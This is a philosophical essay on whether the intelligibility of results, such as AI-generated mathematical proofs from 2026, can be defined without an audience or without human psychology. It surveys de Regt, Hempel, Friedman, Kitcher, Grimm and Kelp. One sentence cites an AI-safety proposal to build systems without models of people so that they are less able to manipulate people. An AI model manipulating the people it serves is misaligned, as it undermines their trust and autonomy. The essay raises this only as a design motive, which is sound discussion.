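# Can intelligibility to people be defined without modelling human cognition?

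## What does it mean to call a result intelligible, and why leave people out of the definition?

A theory, proof or other result is intelligible to an audience if the audience can understand and use it. The audience may be a research community, a class of students, a single reader or, in principle, a machine. Philosophers of science have argued about intelligibility since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly as a side question to the theory of explanation. Mathematicians took it up with some urgency in 2026, when companies began to publish AI-written proofs that few people could follow.

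Understanding something means grasping how or why it is so, beyond knowing that it is so. Someone who hears from a reliable colleague that a theorem holds knows that it is true, and partly understands why if they can also say which step of the proof would fail without a given assumption. Understanding comes in degrees. An explanation here means an answer to the question of why something happens or holds, and an accurate description may not provide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species correctly without explaining anything about its development or behaviour.

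In *From Explanation to Understanding*, the philosopher Henk de Regt (2019) defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attribute to the qualities of a theory that make it easier to use. He concludes that intelligibility is not an intrinsic property of the theory, since ease of use depends on the user's skills and background knowledge. For example, the field equations of general relativity explain why the sun bends starlight. A trained physicist may find that explanation illuminating, while a layperson cannot use it.

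If de Regt is right, a definition of intelligibility has to describe its audience. A reader model is any description of an audience used to decide or predict whether a result is intelligible to that audience. It can be as crude as "knows first-year algebra" or as elaborate as a theory of human memory. The open questions are how detailed a reader model the definition needs and whether it needs one at all. A definition without one would be audience-independent, meaning that it would classify a result the same way for every audience.

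### The manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs also came as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Published counts of these formal versions disagree. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gave 127 problems, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results. By the time of the second count, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen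 others.

Errors were only part of what troubled mathematicians. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". He was complaining that he could not read it, and had not yet judged whether it was correct.

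The same split had appeared a month earlier, after OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians doubted the proof, because the Lean code had compiled. James Maynard of Oxford nonetheless said he found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that a reader cannot tell from the paper which parts are important, which are routine, or how the idea bears on other problems.

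One of the October results has fared better. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which govern the distribution of the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. The weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" is that no zeros have a real part above some fixed boundary below 1. OpenAI's two manuscripts claim boundaries at 7/8 and 11/12, as the newsletter writer kwnorton explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026). Within two weeks number theorists had begun to unpack the argument. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered some of the techniques on which the proof relies.

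So the readers who made progress were partly reading their own work, which suggests that the audience matters a good deal. But the proof also needed no new concepts, and people had edited the 11/12 manuscript for readability before its release. Either fact might explain some of the difference from the Navier–Stokes paper.

Mathematicians have also treated understanding as a duty of authors. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel, had advised OpenAI on the release. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) restates an old norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for it. Before 2026 it was hard to verify an argument without understanding it. Now a person can prompt a system for an argument, have a computer verify it, and understand none of it. A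 summit of 32 mathematicians later in October took a similar position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, and lists human understanding alongside discovery among the aims of work with AI companies.

### Intelligible, true, checkable, short

Intelligibility is separate from truth. The Navier–Stokes proof was correct but unintelligible to most of its first readers. De Regt argues that eighteenth-century chemists could work fluently with the false theory that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, and could construct explanations from it. Feeling that an argument is clear is also not a reliable sign that it is true. Terence Tao of UCLA said of AI-written proofs in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that bad writing used to be a warning, because terrible mathematicians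 were also terrible writers, whereas AI answers "will always look convincing", right or wrong.

Checking a proof and understanding it are different activities. One test of intelligibility, proposed by de Regt, is whether scientists can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory qualitatively, without exact calculation. A proof checker instead goes through every step exactly and needs no view of the whole. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it only as 17 million lines of Lean because, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts, his attempts to get readable text out of Claude had come to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent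 mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had found all the steps valid. They expect to spend months working out how the proof goes.

The checked proof and the readable proof also need not be the same. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team, who found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code still contains a solution, and OpenAI allows that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, someone who worked through all 166 pages would have studied a proof that no machine had verified.

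Length is a poor measure of intelligibility, although it can be measured without knowing who the readers are. The field equations of general relativity fit on one line, but that doesn't help a layperson understand them. Gómez-Serrano thinks that the Navier–Stokes proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing", and adding the signposts he finds missing would probably make it longer. Length does matter at the extreme, since nobody is going to read 250,000 pages, but that is a fact about readers and how much time they have.

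A result can be true, have a proof that a proof checker accepts, and have a short proof. None of these properties depends on the audience, but none is the same as being intelligible, so an audience-independent definition has to use some other property.

### Why anyone would want to leave people out

The older motive comes from the philosophy of science, mainly from Carl Hempel. In the deductive-nomological model, which he set out with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, an explanation is a deductive argument with true premises and a conclusion that describes the thing to explain. At least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs. For example, we can derive where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of the sun and Mars, and their present positions and velocities. Whether this derivation meets Hempel's conditions doesn't depend on who reads it.

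Hempel did connect explanation with understanding. The argument shows that, given the laws and the circumstances, one should have expected the event, and "in this sense" it enables us to understand why the event occurred. This is a thin kind of understanding, available to anyone but not required of any particular person. Michael Scriven wrote in 1962 that a complete answer must relate its subject to "the realm of understanding" in a comprehensible way. Hempel replied that words such as "understanding" and "comprehensible" refer to "the psychological or pragmatic aspects of explanation". As de Regt reconstructs the reply, these aspects vary with the individuals who give or receive the explanation. Psychologists of science may study them, but a philosopher cannot base a standard for good explanations on them, because the standard would vary from reader to reader.

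There is good reason to leave people out of the definition, since an audience's delight in a bad explanation doesn't make the explanation any better. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience whom de Regt discusses, holds that feelings of understanding often mislead and that there can be explanation without understanding. Philosophers call this sort of view an ontic account: something explains because of the information it gives about its subject, whether or not anyone understands it. On an epistemic account, something explains only if it gives understanding to some audience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Hempel and his successors accepted that an audience's background affects what it finds illuminating, but they held that a core notion of explanation can be specified without the psychology of explainers or audiences. Their opponents doubt that any such core exists.

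An argument can satisfy Hempel's objective conditions for explanation without helping anyone understand what it explains. The philosopher Michael Friedman objected in 1974 that a theory of explanation is incomplete until it shows how explanations give understanding. Like Hempel, he wanted objectivity, so he asked for an objective account of understanding. He granted that understanding is a psychological notion, as belief is, but saw no reason why it had to differ from one person to the next. What is comprehensible might be the same for a large class of people. Friedman, and later Philip Kitcher, tried to base an objective account on unification, the derivation of many facts from few assumptions or few kinds of argument.

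Friedman's demand is weaker than it may look. A notion may be constant across a large class of people only because they are alike, so a constant notion need not leave people out.

The newer motive for leaving people out of the definition comes from AI safety. Some researchers have proposed building systems that have no model of people, partly so that the systems are less able to manipulate people. For such a system to aim at results that people can use, somebody must be able to specify "usable by people" without including a description of people.

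### Three claims

"Leaving people out" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

1. The no-audience claim: one can define intelligibility without referring to any audience. The quasi-Riemann proof would get the same verdict for Dunn, for a first-year student and for a machine.
2. The no-psychology claim: the definition has to refer to an audience, but it can describe that audience without a theory of how its members think. It might state how many pages they will read, which theorems they have learned, or what they manage to do with the result on a test.
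3. The separation claim: the definition does need psychology, but the system that produces the result need not contain it. An editor, a panel or a separate program holds the reader model and applies it.

The claim that intelligibility can be defined without psychology depends on what counts as psychology. The encyclopedia entry counts an audience's interests and beliefs as psychological, and by that standard so is even a list of theorems that readers have learned. A narrower definition covers only facts about how people remember, attend and learn. The narrower definition is more useful here, because the claim fails almost immediately under the broader one.

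The motives also call for different claims. Hempel wanted a standard that does not change with the reader, which points to the no-audience claim or something close to it. Friedman's wish could be met by describing what a large class of readers has in common. The separation claim would be enough for the proposal about AI systems.

The manuscript with the 11/12 boundary shows how someone could accept the separation claim and deny the no-audience claim. Suppose a number theorist thinks the manuscript is intelligible to Dunn and Radziwiłł, who know its techniques, but not to a competent geometer who doesn't. Suppose she also thinks a full account of the difference would include facts about how people learn. She then rejects both the no-audience claim and the no-psychology claim. She can still hold that the model needed none of those facts to find a valid argument. Finding the argument and making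 it readable were separate tasks, and people did at least some of the second. They could have used what they knew about number theorists without the model having that knowledge.

OpenAI's model does have information about people. It wrote its manuscripts in a form that people had developed for one another, and it presumably learned a good deal about readers. So the example shows that different parties can do the two jobs, but leaves open how far the first can go without the second. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases. Achieving this through more human editing would fit the separation claim, but training the model on readers' reactions would not.

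Alpöge's proof shows how the separation claim could fail. If nothing in the search favours arguments that people can understand, the result may be too large for any editor to make readable. He expects others to simplify the argument massively, and soon. If they do, they will have derived a readable proof from the output of a search that did not produce one, though Alpöge's expertise guided that search at many points.

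## Is understanding always relative to the person who understands?

De Regt has persistently opposed the no-audience claim, that one can define intelligibility without referring to any audience. His case begins with how we talk. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, note that one can say, without mentioning anybody, that a theory explains a phenomenon, but one can say that the theory gives understanding of the phenomenon only if there is someone who understands. So explanation may be a relation between a theory and a phenomenon, while understanding always involves a person as well.

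It is hard to deny that understanding always involves someone who understands. The dispute is about whether the standard for understanding changes from one person or community to the next. A driving test always has a candidate, but the pass mark can still be the same for every candidate.

### Why skills matter

Suppose a teacher asks a student why global warming happens, and he answers "because of the greenhouse effect". He knows the cause, but De Haro and de Regt (2018), in *A precipice below which lies absurdity?*, argue that he may still not understand why the planet is warming. They treat understanding as a skill, which he has if he can apply what he knows and see what follows in particular cases.

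The way physicists use theories gives another reason to think so. The kinetic theory of gases represents a gas as moving particles that obey Newton's laws. According to Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas doubles when its volume halves at constant temperature. To derive the law from the theory, physicists have to build a model of the gas and choose what to leave out, such as the size of the molecules and the forces between them. Those choices don't follow from the theory or from the data. Physicists learn to make them through training and practice, and De Haro and de Regt hold that strict rules or algorithms cannot replace this skill.

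That is why de Regt ties intelligibility to the qualities that make a theory easier to use. In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book, Lawler lists the main ones as visualisability, appeal to causes and unification. It is enough for one of a theory's representations to have such qualities, so physicists may find the theory unintelligible in one formulation and intelligible in another.

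De Regt's test CIT1 is whether a person can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who knows the kinetic theory can imagine the molecules of a gas in a shrinking container, see that they will hit the walls more often, and conclude without calculating anything that the pressure will rise.

He then argues that a phenomenon is scientifically understood if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent.

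Whether a theory is intelligible depends on context, because it depends on the skills of the people who use it. Visualisability helps only people who are good at reasoning with pictures, and whether someone can see a theory's consequences without calculating depends on what they have practised. Since understanding a phenomenon requires an intelligible theory, it depends on those skills too.

### Pictures of the atom

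The early years of quantum mechanics are a good test of this account, because physicists had two formulations of one theory and disagreed about whether both were intelligible. Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics of 1925 represented atoms by arrays of numbers for the light they emit and absorb, and gave no picture of what an electron does inside an atom. According to MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics*, Erwin Schrödinger said that his wave mechanics, published early in 1926, was inspired by the work of Louis de Broglie, who had proposed that particles such as electrons also behave like waves. Physicists soon found that the two formulations were mathematically equivalent, so experiments could not decide between them.

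Schrödinger thought that his wave mechanics was better than matrix mechanics because people could visualise it. The German word in the dispute, *Anschaulichkeit*, can mean either visualisability or intelligibility. He wrote in 1928 that we cannot really alter our way of thinking in space and time, and that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all". If this claim about the human mind is true, nobody can understand physics without a picture in space and time, whatever their training.

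A string with fixed ends can vibrate only in certain patterns. If an electron in an atom is like a wave in a confined space, it too should have only certain patterns, and so only certain energies. Physicists who had spent years on vibrating strings could see this before they solved any equation, which is why waves appealed to them and why wave mechanics did well by the standard of CIT1.

Heisenberg answered in 1927 by redefining *anschaulich*. He held that we understand a theory in an *anschaulich* way, with or without a picture, once we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in simple cases and know that using it never leads to contradictions. De Regt's early paper *Spacetime visualisation and the intelligibility of physical theories* bases a general conception of intelligibility on Heisenberg's reinterpretation, and CIT1 stays close to it.

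Later physics favoured Heisenberg on this point. Schrödinger's wave for two electrons needs a space of six dimensions, three for each electron, which nobody can picture directly. Physicists have not found any unambiguous way to visualise the structure of an atom, yet they learned to use quantum theory extremely well. De Regt, in *Visualization as a tool for understanding*, concludes that visualisation is an effective tool for understanding but not a necessary condition for it. De Haro and de Regt argue that physicists can use other tools to make even theories of quantum gravity without space and time at the basic level intelligible.

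Simões (2025), in *The confrontation between Schrödinger and Heisenberg on the status of Quantum Mechanics*, reads the dispute as partly about physical reality, so Schrödinger and Heisenberg may have disagreed about more than what makes a theory usable. Luo (2023), in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, points out that the task of understanding quantum mechanics looks finished by the standard of CIT1, yet many physicists agree with Richard Feynman that nobody really understands it. Perhaps Feynman had in mind what the theory tells us about the world, which someone may fail to understand while using the theory fluently. If so, CIT1 captures one kind of understanding but not the kind he found missing.

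### Relative to a context, but not a matter of taste

De Regt thinks intelligibility can depend on the user without being only a preference. Whether a mushroom is edible depends on which animal eats it, but no animal's opinion makes it edible. Likewise, whether a theory is intelligible to a group of physicists depends on the physicists, but an outsider can find out by giving them a problem and seeing whether they recognise what the theory implies. Scriven made a similar point against Hempel in 1962. De Regt and colleagues quote him as saying that understanding, like knowledge, is "objectively testable", and that examinations test both.

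De Regt applies this to the dispute over phlogiston. Phlogiston chemists mostly wanted to explain the properties of substances, such as why metals shine. Antoine Lavoisier, who replaced phlogiston with oxygen, cared more about what substances consist of and how much they weigh. The historian Hasok Chang found that the two sides also ranked virtues differently, with phlogiston chemists preferring completeness and Lavoisier's side simplicity. Chang saw no clear reason to favour either theory at the end of the eighteenth century. De Regt concludes that both gave some understanding in their own context, though chemistry has since changed so much that phlogiston theory has become less intelligible than oxygen theory. De Regt's account therefore lets us judge whether a community understood something, but contains no context-free rule for choosing between theories. He grants that some readers will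 find this too weak.

Lawler finds gaps in the criteria. CIT1 is only a sufficient condition, so a group that fails it may still find the theory intelligible. She also thinks that recognising consequences is a sign of intelligibility rather than what intelligibility consists in. And the criterion for understanding phenomena mentions an explanation but doesn't specify whether one scientist or most of the field must have access to it. This matters for cases like the quasi-Riemann proof, which only a few specialists can follow.

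The philosopher Kareem Khalifa, as Lawler reports, thinks that de Regt's notions of a theory, and of an explanation "based on" a theory, are too broad. De Regt wants to exclude intelligent design because nobody can use its principles to build specific, empirically adequate explanations. But he allows loosely stated principles in psychology and sociology, and Khalifa doesn't see why those are in better standing. Khalifa also raises a standard puzzle. We can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but most people would deny that the shadow explains the height. De Regt accepts that in some contexts it does.

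In his 2019 article, de Regt answers the general charge that his notion is empty because people could learn to use any theory. He says that in a particular context, some theories are still preferable to others and claims to understanding can be checked. That answers the charge for a given community, but it does not resolve the flagpole case, where the question is whether context should matter at all.

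In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2005) proposed that scientists can understand only if their skills suit the virtues of the theory. Steffen Ducheyne thinks this criterion is too strong. He argues that Christiaan Huygens could understand Newton's position on gravity, both qualitatively and quantitatively, even though he had a different view of nature and different convictions about what counts as a proper explanation.

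De Regt's later formulation can accommodate Huygens, because it treats CIT1 as sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility and separates the intelligibility of a theory from the understanding of phenomena. Huygens could have found Newton's theory intelligible while refusing to accept it as an explanation of why bodies fall. Even so, the case suggests that people in quite different contexts can still understand one another. Newton and Huygens shared a command of mathematics, which may have mattered more than their differences about causes.

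### What another species would change

De Regt's definition of intelligibility would still make sense for another species. One could replace "scientists" with any creatures that use theories, though different qualities might help them. CIT1 is more closely tied to people, because it depends on exact calculation being slow and laborious for us. That is why recognising a consequence without exact calculation is a sign of insight in humans. It would show little in a creature that solved equations as easily as we see colours, and such a creature might use a theory superbly without ever reasoning qualitatively. De Regt can allow for this, since he expects there to be other tests of intelligibility.

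He also concedes in a footnote that some theories may be unintelligible in practice because they are too complex for the human mind. Retraining the audience would not help, because the limit would come from something all human audiences share. His historical method is not well suited to finding such a limit. Historians can see that physicists in 1850 wanted mechanical models and that physicists in 1950 did without them, but they cannot see what difference human memory makes, because every physicist they study has a human memory.

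Jan Faye, whose theory de Regt compares with his own, makes room for such constants. Faye, who draws on cognitive science and evolutionary theory, holds that understanding a state of affairs means connecting one's belief about it to one's other beliefs and background knowledge in a way one's own norms allow. Communities construct these norms locally, but he thinks there are also underlying cognitive standards that humans inherit. Only the norms would change from one community to another, though the inherited standards could also be different in another species.

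### What people grasp

Stephen Grimm, a philosopher at Fordham University, argues that understanding depends more on how the world is. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge. As with other knowledge, a person can believe that she has it and be wrong. Luck can also prevent understanding, just as someone whose well-supported belief is true only by accident doesn't have knowledge.

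Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that a person who understands primarily grasps real causal relationships rather than propositions. More broadly, the relationships can be modal, meaning that they concern what could or must be the case. On this view, a student who can only repeat "the greenhouse effect" has accepted a true sentence but hasn't grasped the relationship it describes. If he had, he should be able to tell roughly what would happen to the temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide changed. Grasping a relationship therefore brings an ability with it, but for Grimm the ability matters because it tracks something real.

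Grimm, as de Regt quotes him, holds that genuine understanding requires a grasp that is accurate, "subjectively justified" and reliably connected to how the world is. The person's background matters to subjective justification, which depends on what else they believe. Accuracy and reliability do not depend on those beliefs in the same way, since believing a mistaken picture of the world cannot make it accurate.

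Standards for what counts as understanding have also shifted. Grimm's *Understanding* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts the demanding ancient notion of *episteme* with our readiness to credit people with low-grade understanding. Today we would say that a child understands why a glass shattered, while an ancient philosopher might have required a systematic grasp of how such things are connected. We and the philosopher could agree about which relationships there are to grasp, but disagree about how much of them a person must grasp to count as understanding.

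The relationships in the world would be the same for any species. Grimm treats grasping them as a psychological act, so it is less clear that grasping would be the same too. *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* describes two theories of this act. If grasping consists of drawing inferences, any good reasoner could do it. If it consists of conscious experience, a creature without experiences could draw every inference correctly and still grasp nothing. The difference would matter if the audience were a machine, but a definition of intelligibility based on what people can do with a result doesn't need to settle which theory is right.

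### Why the feeling is a poor guide

Understanding would be entirely relative to the person if it were a feeling. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that scientists throughout history have felt they understood things when their explanations were wrong, and could not detect this by introspection. *Understanding Physics* (2021) concludes that a sense of transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, which depends on explanations that are at least approximately correct.

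Petri Ylikoski, writing in the volume edited by de Regt and colleagues, thinks that illusions of understanding actively harm research. He sees peer review as a partial defence, since it exposes private insights to other people's criticism. He also values diagrams and other external representations, because they put an intuition in a form that others can test. Grimm and Peter Lipton, in the same volume, think that the "aha" experience has some epistemic value, while de Regt thinks it has none.

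Trout's warning therefore does little to weaken de Regt's account. CIT1 concerns what people can do with a theory, and someone who feels enlightened by a theory but can't recognise its consequences doesn't meet the criterion. De Regt's *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009) accordingly rejects Trout's wider view that only the objective side of explanation matters to science. The warning is a stronger objection to measuring intelligibility by asking readers whether they feel they have understood, and it is one reason to test what they can do instead. This feeling is also the part of human understanding that we have least reason to expect in another species.

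### Fixed standards

Kelp's *Understanding Phenomena* gives the clearest alternative to de Regt. On his account, someone with fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of a phenomenon, such as an omniscient God, has maximal understanding of it. Lesser degrees of understanding approximate this ideal, which is the same for everyone.

Context matters only when we say outright that someone "understands", when it sets how close to the maximum they must be. For example, we might say that a family doctor understands diabetes when she is talking to a patient but hesitate to say so at a conference of specialists, even though she knows exactly as much in both places. Christoph Baumberger's *Explicating objectual understanding* also lets context set the threshold, but it has no single ideal of knowledge. It grades people by how well they can use a theory, how well the theory fits the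 facts and how well they can justify their commitment to it.

Kelp's ideal would be the same for another species, since it describes what there is to know and how the knowledge fits together, but the threshold would change. The scale between them is harder to judge. If one person knows the chemistry of a disease and another knows its course in patients, which of them is nearer to the ideal may depend on what the person asking cares about, unless there is a measure of comprehensiveness that everybody must accept.

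The larger difficulty is that Kelp's theory grades how well people understand, while intelligibility is a quality of results. A mathematician who knew every line of the 17 million lines of code that prove the Riemann hypothesis, and every connection between them, would understand the proof extremely well, but the code could still be unintelligible to mathematicians as they are. To get a notion of intelligibility from Kelp's theory, one would have to ask how far a result moves a particular reader towards the ideal. That depends on what the reader already knows and can take in, so intelligibility would still be relative to an audience even though the ideal is fixed.

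Michael Strevens and Khalifa instead tie understanding to correct explanation. For Strevens, a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a correct explanation of it, and for Khalifa she has to know one. They disagree with de Regt most clearly about false theories. De Regt (2014) argues in *Scientific understanding* that the crucial condition for understanding is an intelligible theory, which need not be true. In the sixteenth century, astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre could predict the positions of the planets better than the first followers of Copernicus. On de Regt's view, it seems to follow that they understood the planets' apparent backward motion better than people who had the sun in the right place. De Regt and his co-author Victor Gijsbers accept that consequence. Strevens and Khalifa can avoid it, because an explanation that gets the arrangement of the planets wrong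 isn't correct.

I think this is the better verdict on whether the astronomers understood the planets, but de Regt may still be right that the old theory was more intelligible to them. Strevens and Khalifa give a reason to keep truth in the account of understanding, but they don't give one for defining intelligibility without reference to an audience.

Most of what these accounts say would also apply to another species. A correct explanation of the tides would be correct for any creature, even if grasping it took a different kind of mind. But this assumes that an explanation's correctness doesn't depend on its audience, which some philosophers deny. On Bas van Fraassen's theory, explanations are answers to why-questions, and the context determines which of the scientifically relevant factors count as an answer. According to de Regt, Strevens calls this relativism. Showing that it is mistaken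 requires an audience-independent account of what makes a derivation explanatory, which Friedman and Kitcher hoped to get from unification.

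## Does unification measure understanding without reference to an audience?

Van Fraassen's theory sets no limit on which factors a context may make relevant. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher repeats an argument that he and Wesley Salmon had made against this. For any two true statements, A and B, we can stipulate that only A is relevant to the question "why B?", and A then explains B under the theory. Kitcher concluded that a theory of explanation must specify which kinds of relevance are genuine. If unification can settle this by counting assumptions or arguments, we don't need to know who the reader is.

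### Friedman counts laws

Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory of gases. Without the theory, physicists had to accept three separate facts: that gases approximately obey the Boyle–Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature; that they obey Graham's law on how fast they diffuse; and that they have the specific heat capacities they do. The theory lets physicists accept only that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also account for the orbits of planets and the motion of falling bodies. Friedman thought understanding comes from reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, quote his claim that a world with fewer independent phenomena "is, other things equal, more comprehensible".

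Logic alone doesn't determine how many laws a statement contains. Someone could join Galileo's law of falling bodies to the Boyle–Charles law with an "and" and claim to have reduced two laws to one. We can't rule this out by saying that the joint statement is really two laws, because the same reasoning would let us count any law as any number of laws. Newtonian mechanics, for example, entails Galileo's law, so it is logically equivalent to the pair of statements "Galileo's law holds" and "if Galileo's law holds, then so does Newtonian mechanics".

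Friedman therefore counted only statements that are independently acceptable. Roughly, one statement is acceptable independently of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting it that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the other. Our only reason to believe "if Galileo's law holds, then so does Newtonian mechanics" may be that we already believe Newtonian mechanics, so splitting mechanics into Galileo's law and this conditional doesn't make it two laws. Galileo's law and the Boyle–Charles law each have their own evidence, so they still count as two laws when joined into one statement. On Friedman's definition, one law explains another if it entails the other, the other is acceptable independently of it, and it reduces the number of independently acceptable laws.

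Kitcher objected in 1976 that Friedman's definition rules out good explanations. The Boyle–Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics together explain how an ideal gas expands when it exchanges no heat with its surroundings. But the two laws are independently acceptable, so joining them doesn't reduce the number of laws we have to accept independently, and by his definition they explain nothing together.

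Many philosophers took this objection to be fatal, but Roche and Sober think a small change meets it. They require every term in the premises to matter to the derivation, so that replacing it with another could make the argument invalid. By this standard "F and G" does not entail F, because the derivation does not need G, and so a joint statement cannot explain its own parts. The two gas laws can still explain the law of expansion, provided they also yield at least two other independent laws, because two laws then account for three or more.

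Roche and Sober think a different problem is more serious. Suppose Ana has evidence for Kepler's laws from her telescope, evidence for Galileo's law from dropping balls, and further evidence for Newtonian mechanics. Ben has only the evidence for Newtonian mechanics, and he believes the other laws because he can derive them from it. On Friedman's definition, mechanics explains Galileo's law for Ana but not for Ben, although they accept the same laws. Roche and Sober find this unacceptable. Whether one event caused another doesn't depend on whether anyone has evidence for it, and they see no reason why it should be different when one law explains another. Defining explanation relative to a scientific community instead of a single person doesn't help, since two communities could differ as Ana and Ben do.

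If Friedman were to say instead that two laws are independently acceptable when someone could have suitable evidence, whether or not anyone does, then almost everything would be independent. "All ravens are black" splits into "all male ravens are black" and "all other ravens are black", and someone could have evidence for either half alone. Every law splits in this way, so no law would reduce the number of laws, and no law would explain anything. Roche and Sober allow that some other account of independence might escape the dilemma.

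So Friedman's count is useless unless it depends on an audience. That dependence is odd, because the count varies with how Ana and Ben came to believe the laws but not with whether either of them can follow the derivation.

### Kitcher counts patterns

In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Kitcher proposed a different kind of unification, which he developed in his 1989 essay. He thought that science gives us understanding by showing us how to use the same kinds of argument again and again, so he counted arguments rather than laws.

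An argument pattern is a template for arguments with rules for filling it in. *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* (Roland 2008) gives one of Kitcher's toy examples. Two groups of organisms, G and H, descend from a common ancestor. Members of the ancestral group had trait F. F is heritable. Nothing intervened to change F. Therefore, members of G and H have F. The filling instructions are to replace F with the name of a trait, and G and H with the names of groups of organisms. Kitcher adds a classification, which records which lines are premises and which follow from the others. Putting in cats, dogs and hair gives a derivation of the fact that cats and dogs have hair.

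Patterns differ in stringency, which is how hard it is for an argument to fit them. The loosest possible pattern would fit every argument, and the strictest would fit only one.

Kitcher then considers K, the set of all statements that the scientific community accepts. There are many ways to derive some of these statements from others. Each way uses certain patterns, and anyone who uses a pattern has to accept all the acceptable arguments that fit it. For example, someone who explains the orbit of Mars with a pattern cannot reject the same kind of explanation for Venus. Kitcher ranks the sets of derivations by their unifying power, which rises with the number of different conclusions and the stringency of the patterns, and falls with the number of patterns. He calls the best set the explanatory store. A derivation is an acceptable explanation if it belongs to the store, so we cannot tell whether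 an argument explains anything from that argument alone.

Suppose K contains twelve facts that a community wants to explain: the times six stones took to fall from rest and six blocks of ice took to slide from rest down smooth slopes. K also contains the distances and the angles of the slopes. One pattern covers all twelve facts: the object moved a distance d from rest down a smooth slope of angle θ; objects on such slopes accelerate at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity; therefore the object took √(2d / (g sin θ)) seconds. A vertical drop is a slope of 90 degrees, for which sin θ is 1. The community could also use separate patterns for drops and slopes, explain only the drops, or use the empty pattern "P, therefore P", with any accepted statement in place of P.

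| Store | Patterns | Conclusions | Stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern for slopes and drops | 1 | 12 | High |
| Separate patterns for slopes and drops | 2 | 12 | High |
| The pattern for drops only | 1 | 6 | High |
| The empty pattern | 1 | 12, and everything else in K | None |

The single pattern for slopes and drops ranks above the pattern for drops only because it gives twice as many conclusions. It also ranks above the separate patterns because it gives the same conclusions with one pattern fewer. The separate patterns are slightly more stringent, since each covers fewer cases, but Kitcher counts it as a gain when one new pattern absorbs two old ones, as Maxwell's theory did for light and electromagnetism. The empty pattern has the best combination of many conclusions and few patterns, and only its lack of stringency keeps it out of the explanatory store.

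### Patterns that explain nothing

Stringency does not rule out a cleverer version of the empty pattern. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, shows how to build one from any pattern. In our example, the pattern could be "the object took t seconds to reach the bottom, therefore the object took t seconds to reach the bottom", restricted to the twelve objects and times that the good pattern yields. This single pattern has twelve conclusions and allows no more substitutions than the good pattern, so it is just as unifying by Kitcher's measure. Every fact would then explain itself. Philosophers call this problem spurious unification.

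Kitcher anticipated this problem in 1981 and ruled out any pattern that could derive every sentence if we relaxed its filling instructions. This rule excludes "P, therefore P", but Gijsbers argues that it also excludes some good explanations. For example, if John planted this rose and plants only red roses, we can explain by logic alone why the rose is red, but the pattern behind that explanation would derive anything if we relaxed its instructions. The rule still allows the pattern about reaching the bottom, because its conclusion has to be about how long something took, however much we relax its instructions.

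In 1989 Kitcher added a ban on patterns that use artificial predicates, such as "is either a rose or a Tuesday". This doesn't seem to help either, because the instructions for the bad pattern can specify an object that moved from rest down a smooth slope and the number of seconds it took, and neither description is artificial.

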